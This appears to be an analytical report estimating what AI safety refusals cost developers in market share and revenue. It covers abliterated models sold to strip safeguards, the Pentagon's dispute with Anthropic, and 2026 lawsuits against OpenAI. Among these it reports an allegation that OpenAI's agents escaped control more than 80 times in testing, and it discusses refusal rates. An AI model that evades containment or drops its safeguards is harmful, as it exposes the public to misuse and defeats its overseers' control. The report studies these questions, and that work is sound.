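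Verified access excludes some buyers. In an earlier October version of its page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Firms that want to sell a security product whose users can prompt Claude directly can't yet apply. These firms may still want another supplier, however fast Anthropic reviews applications.

Developers also compete on how far they relax safeguards. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as a more open alternative to Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos. The positions have since partly reversed. An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards, whereas an individual with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

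OpenAI could use its own records to measure how much refusals matter to these customers. Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. If most members kept using the older model for security work, they would be accepting a less capable model to avoid refusals. Use of GPT-5.5-Cyber would provide a similar test. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so customers with access to both had little reason to choose it except to avoid refusals.

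### Selling fewer refusals to businesses

Abliteration AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, offers professional buyers another way around refusals. According to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026), it released its latest model, an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on August 31, 2026. The model still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Abliteration AI says the model fully retains the original's reasoning and coding ability, but the abliterated Qwen model's lower score on TruthfulQA gives some reason to doubt this.

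Plans for the service described in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) start at $20 a month. A security tester might well pay that to avoid finding a suitable computer and setting up a free abliterated model, so part of the price is for convenience.

Wright thinks the company is targeting developers annoyed by strict safeguards, especially those on Claude Fable 5. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, supports this. The search terms in its code include "claude refused prompt alternative". According to the page, customers can switch by changing one web address in their existing software. The intended customers it lists include security testers, content moderators, machine-learning researchers, defence contractors and businesses that need training data other models refuse to write.

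The same page also advertises ways to restrict the model. Under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned.", it offers a gateway that checks every request against rules the customer has written. The gateway can allow a request, refuse it, rewrite it, remove private details or pass it to someone for review. In the company's examples, the gateway allows a security team's request for an exploit, refuses a request for help harassing a coworker, and removes a patient's details before the request reaches the model. Each project can have its own key, and the reasons for each decision go to logging systems the customer chooses.

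These features suggest that Abliteration AI expects businesses to want control over the rules rather than no rules. A bank might want a model that writes exploits for its security team but never discusses them with customers, and a developer's single set of rules may not allow for both. Anthropic's programme can also distinguish between teams, but Anthropic decides what each team may do, while Abliteration AI leaves most of that decision to the bank. Abliteration AI also advertises that it keeps no customer data by default, which would suit a buyer who can't accept Anthropic's data retention.

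A sales page is weak evidence of what customers want, and without customer numbers nobody can tell how many want what it describes. Large companies also routinely require audit logs and access controls, so a vendor would probably need to offer them regardless of what its model refused. The most useful figure would be the share of paying customers who turn the gateway on and write rules for it. If only 5 percent did, the apparent interest in control would mostly reflect the vendor's marketing.

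The gateway protects a business from its own staff and users but does little to protect the public from a malicious customer, who can write permissive rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in altered copies of mainstream models.

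Mills reports that, in testing, the company's models wrote code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. In a separate test in May, the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice used abliteration tools to remove safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. Anyone with these tools could do the same, so closing this one company would leave most of the risk in place. But a hosted service makes altered models easier to use, particularly for people without technical skills.

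### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had far more bargaining power than a security firm. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military prototypes, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion to describe the dispute that followed. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to replace such limits with permission for all lawful uses.

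The later court dates in this timeline come from Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
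|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply-chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders its removal within 180 days |
| March 26 | A California judge suspends one of two designations |
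| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other |
| August 27 | The California judge strikes down the first designation |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the second by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The penalties went beyond a lost contract. DW reports that the president's order covered all federal agencies, and that other defence contractors had to certify that they didn't use Anthropic's models in their government work.

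The Pentagon's case was partly about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo set out most of the reasons, cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards and parameters. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable the software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It gave the court press reports that it had asked the software company Palantir about Claude's role in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

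The court also found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The opinion therefore describes two grievances, one over what the contract allowed and one over what the model would do. Accepting the Pentagon's clause would have settled only the grievance over the contract, unless Anthropic also retrained Claude.

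### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts were applying different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under the ruling, the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it may not use other powers to punish the company for offering them.

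In Washington, the majority applied a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security. It held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever their motive. The judges thought Anthropic met that test because it influences what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing limits on use. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

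The second designation remains in force. In the Washington Examiner's undated report *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Michael confirms that the designation applies to the department and its contractors. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

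### What the Pentagon got from Anthropic's rivals

The Pentagon also seems to have wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained an expanded version of OpenAI's contract that called for "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version.

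OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A government lawyer told Biddle that the version was final, then retracted that a few hours later. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase wasn't in any current contract with OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Both accounts are evidence of demand, since even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording. But if OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon dropped the clause and kept the supplier. That would mean it wanted fewer refusals but did not insist on them, although it did insist on the right to every lawful use.

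The Pentagon carried out its threat to switch. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael had written the case against Anthropic, so his comparison is not neutral. Another official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the difference on missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than on refusals.

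Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so the Pentagon might have added some other suppliers anyway. But it could have added ChatGPT and Grok without removing Claude. The removal is therefore good evidence of how strongly the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms.

### Separating demand from punishment

The Pentagon had built Claude into its classified systems and chose to replace it rather than accept two limits on its use, which is unusually clear evidence that this buyer would switch models over restrictions. The decision doesn't show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, because a military customer might reject any clause that lets a supplier question an operation, even if it never intended to do what the clause forbids. Like the businesses that Abliteration AI hopes to attract, the Pentagon seems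 to have wanted to set the rules itself.

Verified access couldn't have satisfied the customer, because Anthropic already knew who it was and had relaxed its terms for national-security work. The two disagreed over what a legitimate government should be able to do with the model, and an identity check can't settle that.

The direct loss to Anthropic was small. The contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.6 percent of the $33.2 billion the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. That figure excludes sales through contractors such as Palantir. The indirect loss could be much larger. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

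A researcher should exclude that indirect loss from any estimate of demand for fewer restrictions. If an aircraft maker drops Claude to protect its military sales, it may have had no objection to Anthropic's limits and may even have liked them. Its lost spending is a cost of keeping the safeguard, but it results from one customer's legal powers. An ordinary company that disliked the same terms could only have taken its own business elsewhere. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* mentions fears in March that the label could make Anthropic an industry pariah, but the share of Ramp's customers that paid Anthropic kept rising.

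### Did consumers reward Anthropic?

The evidence on consumers is much weaker. Some people objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and protesters gathered at the Capitol on March 6. Kharazian thought a backlash against OpenAI had helped Anthropic, but Ramp's data cover businesses, not consumers. Nobody can tell from a protest how many people deleted ChatGPT or installed Claude, or whether they switched back a month later.

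App-tracking companies estimate daily installs and uninstalls, but these figures can make a short burst of anger look enormous. Suppose an app has 50 million users and normally loses 50,000 a day. If uninstalls quadruple for three days, the headline is a 300 percent increase, but the app has lost only 450,000 more users than usual, or 0.9 percent of the total. Store rankings also exaggerate short surges because they depend heavily on recent downloads. An app can briefly reach first place while its rival has many times more users.

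A reaction matters commercially only if it lasts. In Zou's survey, conducted about three months after the designation, only 7 percent of users relied mainly on Claude. Even if all of them chose it because of the dispute, they were a small share of users.

Any increase in Claude's users could also have several causes. Weeks of news coverage introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it. Some will have installed it because they disliked the president or OpenAI, and others because friends recommended Claude Code. Comparing Claude with Gemini could help separate some of these motives, because Google had a Pentagon contract too. Claude should have gained users from both ChatGPT and Gemini if people were rewarding Anthropic's limits, but Gemini should have gained users as well if they were mainly punishing OpenAI.

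Even people who did switch because of Anthropic's limits would have been rewarding how the company treats other people, and might still have been annoyed when Claude refused one of their own requests.

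## Combining the measures into an estimate of lost market share and revenue

Downloads, votes, prices and cancellations are measured in different units, and none of them alone shows how much market share or revenue a developer loses because of a safeguard. A simple market model can combine some of them using four inputs: how good each AI model is, how often it refuses, how much users mind refusals, and how many of their prompts are affected.

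### A strict model and a permissive one

The first step is to split prompts into ordinary ones, which neither model refuses, and risky ones, which a safeguard might block. The risky group includes a novelist's question about poison as well as a poisoner's, because a model often can't tell them apart. Each model then gets a score for each type of prompt:

score = quality − (refusal rate × cost of a refusal)

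The logit formula from choice experiments then turns the two models' scores into shares.

In an invented example, a strict model has a quality of 1 and a permissive model has a quality of 0. Five percent of prompts are risky, and the strict model refuses 80 percent of those while the permissive model refuses 10 percent. If a model is certain to refuse a prompt, its value to the user falls by 4 units. On ordinary prompts, the strict model's share is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 73.1 percent.

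| Type of prompt | Share of all prompts | Strict model's score | Permissive model's score | Strict model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Risky | 5% | 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 14.2% |
| All | 100% | | | 70.2% |

If neither model refused anything, the strict model would receive 73.1 percent of all prompts. Its refusals reduce that share by 2.9 percentage points, or about 4 percent of the traffic it would otherwise receive. If the permissive model also refused 80 percent of risky prompts, both scores would fall by the same 3.2 units, and the strict model's share would return to 73.1 percent. In this calculation, a safeguard reduces market share only to the extent that rivals don't have it.

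The 4-unit penalty for refusing is probably a little high. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 4 percent of votes against normal replies. Between models of equal quality, a 4 percent chance of winning implies a gap of 3.2 units, and counting ties as half a win would make the gap smaller. But the exact penalty has little effect on the strict model's overall share, which would be 71.5 percent with a 2-unit penalty and 69.5 percent even if users disliked refusals so much that they never sent it a risky prompt.

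The calculation also assumes that people pick a model before they know whether it will refuse. But voters on Chatbot Arena see both replies before they choose, and sometimes both models refuse or neither does. If the two models refuse independently, averaging over the possible outcomes gives the strict model 24.4 percent of risky prompts and 70.7 percent overall.

### When the loss becomes large

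The strict model's loss is proportional to the risky share of prompts, at 0.59 points for every 1 percent.

| Risky prompts | Strict model's overall share | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.5% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 70.2% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 61.3% | 11.8 |
| 50% | 43.6% | 29.5 |

The strict model loses its lead when risky prompts reach about 39 percent of the total. General chatbots are unlikely to be near that share, but a service for security testers or adult role play could easily exceed it.

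A risky share of 5 percent is probably also too high for a general chatbot. In the example, the strict model refuses 4 percent of all prompts, compared with an ethical refusal rate of 2.66 percent in Pasch's data and less than 1 percent in recent tests of harmless requests on sensitive topics. A risky share of 1 percent looks more realistic and gives a loss of 0.6 points. Models with strict filters on whole subjects, such as Claude Fable 5, would lose more.

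More accurate refusals would also reduce the loss. If half of the prompts the strict model refused were harmless and it began answering them, its loss would fall from 2.9 points to 1.4.

### An estimate from real votes

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimated a model of this kind from Chatbot Arena votes. The model covers whether a user writes a risky prompt and which reply the user prefers, given that an AI model may refuse. Kireyev and Vitorino used it to work out how different moderation policies would change the market shares of proprietary and open-source models.

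The paper found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more often. Their strict moderation made the market less concentrated, because it let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, concentration could increase in favour of the proprietary models. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

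The invented example helps explain both results. On risky prompts, the difference in refusal rates gives the permissive model an advantage of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 units. It could therefore be 2.8 units worse than the strict model in quality and still win half of the risky prompts, although it would win only 6 percent of ordinary ones. The strict developer's refusals make quality matter much less in this part of the market, which lets a weak competitor win business there.

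A uniform policy removes that advantage. Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In the example, the score is about 5,810 when the models have different policies and 6,070 when they have the same one. The score is the same whether both models refuse 80 percent of risky prompts or 10 percent, so the increase comes from the policies being identical, not from how strict they are.

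The amount of risky use depends on strictness. Suppose people can also give up on a risky prompt, and giving up has a score of −1. They abandon 32 percent of risky prompts when the two models have different policies, and 71 percent when both models refuse 80 percent of risky prompts. In the second case, the strict model regains its 73.1 percent share of the prompts that people still send, but far fewer risky prompts reach either model. A regulator who wants less misuse and more competition therefore faces a trade-off. Kireyev and Vitorino describe it as an efficient frontier, meaning the set of policies where a regulator can't improve safety without increasing concentration, or reduce concentration without making safety worse.

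The division between strict proprietary models and permissive open ones fits some newer models poorly. In the 2025 test by Teknium and colleagues, xAI's proprietary Grok 4 complied far more often than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Chatbot Arena users also pay nothing for any model, so an estimate based on their votes leaves out the lower prices of open models. Including prices would probably raise the open models' share of ordinary prompts and make those models less dependent on risky prompts.

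The example also treats all users as alike. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) show how to relax that assumption in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They used 128,317 votes from the same site, covering 105 models, and allowed each user to value accuracy, length and formatting differently. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users varied widely in how much they cared about it.

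To see how much these differences matter, they simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' replies. Its replies beat the best single model's 54 percent of the time when it chose by prompt alone, and 65 percent when it also took the user's tastes into account. In the second case, the most popular model supplied only 29 percent of the replies. A weaker model can therefore attract many users without refusing less, and a researcher who ignores this could wrongly conclude that customers chose a model for its permissiveness when they preferred its style.

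Their model has no variable for refusals. A researcher could use Pasch's classifier to add one and let users differ in how much a refusal puts them off. That would help to show whether a small group minds refusals intensely, which can't be seen from the average loss alone.

A logit with only two AI models assumes that any use one loses goes to the other. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that this often fails. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell, but use of rival models showed no obvious drop. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking use from any of the models he compared it with. A permissive model could likewise attract prompts that people would not otherwise have sent, and those prompts would not be a loss to the strict developer.

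### From prompts to revenue

A developer that loses 4 percent of its prompts doesn't necessarily lose 4 percent of its revenue. A subscriber who sends refused prompts to a free model may keep paying $20 a month for the strict one, and the strict model's developer saves the cost of answering those prompts. The 43 percent of users in Zou's survey who already split their tasks between assistants could do this without changing their habits.

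The loss also depends on who sends the risky prompts. In a market of 1,000 users, the example's loss of 2.9 points is 29 users. If 50 users send only risky prompts, most of those who use the strict model will probably leave, whereas perhaps nobody will leave if all 1,000 send a risky prompt occasionally.

Many of the users who leave pay nothing. In Zou's survey, 32 percent of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, either their own or one from an employer or school. If the 29 users were typical of ChatGPT's, about 9 would be on paid plans, and the developer would lose roughly $190 a month. The share of users with a paid plan was 34 percent for Claude, 21 percent for Grok and 18 percent for Gemini. Grok's permissive reputation evidently hasn't given it an unusually high share of users on paid plans, though the four products differ in many other ways.

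Multihoming protects revenue much less when customers pay by use, as most of Anthropic's business customers do. A company that sends refused requests to another supplier immediately stops paying Anthropic for them. Fradkin found that popular applications, including the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, used several models at once. SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, used DeepSeek and Claude most. Claude evidently kept some role-play business despite its restrictions, although these totals don't show whether the same people used both models.

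A fuller estimate has to include what a safeguard brings in as well as what it drives away:

net cost = revenue from customers lost − revenue from customers gained through trust − legal and incident costs avoided

A negative result means that the safeguard pays for itself. Strictly, the first two terms should be profits, since a developer may lose money on some users. The formula also leaves out the cost of building and running the safeguard. The available data cover some of the three terms much better than others.

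| Term | Available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lost | Votes, usage shares, a few disputed contracts | Cancellations that a safeguard caused |
| Customers gained through trust | Business spending, trust rankings | Comparisons between equally good models |
| Legal and incident costs avoided | Lawsuits, incident reports | Damages, and how far a safeguard lowers the risk |

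Trust may do more to keep customers than to attract them. In Zou's survey, 76 percent of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted assistants. That was 35 points higher than among people who only knew of it, the largest gap for any assistant. If using Claude builds trust, a researcher who looks only at new customers will miss the part of the benefit that appears as lower churn.

How a developer charges may also affect how much it gains from making its AI model safer. In Tsoy's economic model of a provider that sells to competing firms, the provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token. Token fees raise the firms' costs on every sale, so they use the AI model less, and the provider collects less of the benefit of added safety.

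### What the lawsuits of 2026 add

Recent lawsuits show that legal costs are a real risk, but they don't yet provide a figure for the formula. The largest case so far may be California's suit against OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

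California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It is suing partly under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

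*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argues the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If that is right and every developer eventually pays, the cost will shift little market share, just as a uniform moderation policy would. If only OpenAI pays, its rivals will gain an advantage even if their safeguards are no better.

Other suits concern harm to users. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, making many of the same claims that states had recently settled with Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight complaints share outside lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than eight.

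Two days later, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

These are allegations, and a developer's total legal bill isn't the number the formula needs. A safeguard gets credit only for the costs it prevents:

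costs avoided = (chance of the loss without the safeguard − chance with it) × size of the loss

Different safeguards also prevent different losses. Stricter refusals for ChatGPT's customers wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's own agents from escaping a test, but better containment might have, without annoying customers. The lawsuits over suicide and mental health are more relevant to safeguards that users notice, such as age checks and how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis.

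Promising safety can also create legal costs. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive. If a developer's safeguards fail, it may face a larger claim because it advertised them, which could offset some of the revenue it gained through customers' trust.

Higher legal costs should lead companies to invest more in safety, but less than proportionally. In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents raise b, the sensitivity of a firm's costs to safety. The amount of safety training that a firm wants is proportional to

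b^(1/(1 + β))

where β is how easily the model learns from examples. If β is 1, doubling b raises the desired amount of training by 41 percent. Tsoy finds a similar result when the provider is liable for accidents.

A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on poorly measured terms. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year, and a safeguard drives away prompts worth $40 million. Most of the affected customers keep their subscriptions, so the developer loses only $10 million. It gains $5 million from customers who trust it more. The safeguard also lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million judgment from 4 percent to 2 percent, which saves $10 million on average. Overall, the developer gains $5 million. If the chance fell only to 3 percent, the developer would break even. If the affected customers paid by use and the developer lost the full $40 million, the safeguard would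 cost it $25 million overall.

Nobody can currently tell whether stricter safeguards reduce that risk by 1 percentage point or 2. Researchers could start by comparing legal claims per million users at developers with stricter and looser safeguards. They would need to adjust for each developer's wealth, since a large company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit than a small host of uncensored models.

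### Three common claims

In the market model, downloads show that some people want to send risky prompts, but they don't show what fraction of all prompts is risky or whether anyone stopped paying. Even millions of downloads therefore don't prove that safety is uncompetitive, though people sometimes cite them as proof. For recent models on Ollama, abliterated versions had about 1 percent as many downloads as the originals. If about 1 percent of prompts were also risky, the strict model in the example would lose 0.6 points. It would lose a tenth of its traffic if about 12 percent of prompts were risky.

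The claim is much more plausible for specialised markets, such as security testing, where a large share of prompts can trigger a safeguard. Better evidence would be a study that followed paying customers and found that those who installed an uncensored model cancelled more often than similar customers who didn't.

Anthropic's growth among businesses does not prove that safety helps sales. A strict model can lead the market and still lose customers because of its refusals, as it does in the example. Suppose its quality rises from 1 to 1.5 and its refusals don't change. Its share grows from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, but would be about 3 points higher without the refusals. Better quality explains all of the growth, though someone who saw only the growth might credit the safeguards.

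Claude's popularity for programming suggests that quality explains much of Anthropic's real growth too. Safety could still have helped, but confirming that would require comparing Claude with a rival of the same quality and price.

Finally, even if refusals cost a developer little revenue, deeper alignment methods could cost it more. These methods change how a developer trains, tests or supervises a model, such as training it to report its own mistakes or holding back a release for months of checks. Refusals have a small effect in the example mainly because they affect only 5 percent of prompts, whereas a training method can change the quality of every answer.

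Lowering the strict model's quality by about 0.15 units on all prompts would reduce its market share as much as refusing 80 percent of the risky ones. Users would barely notice the difference, since the slightly worse model would still win 46 percent of the time against an otherwise identical one. Likewise, a method that made every answer slightly more reliable could gain more market share than a strict refusal policy loses.

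Some safety methods can also delay a model's release, though a refusal policy needn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue typically halves within about 12 weeks of its launch period, so a three-month delay could use up much of the time in which a model sells best.

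Researchers can therefore learn very little about the cost of deeper methods from measuring refusals. That cost could be much higher, or even negative, so they would have to measure it separately by comparing versions of a model with and without the method on quality, running cost and release date. If every developer had to adopt the same method, most of the loss in market share would disappear, as it does with uniform refusals, but customers would still be affected if the method made models slower or weaker.
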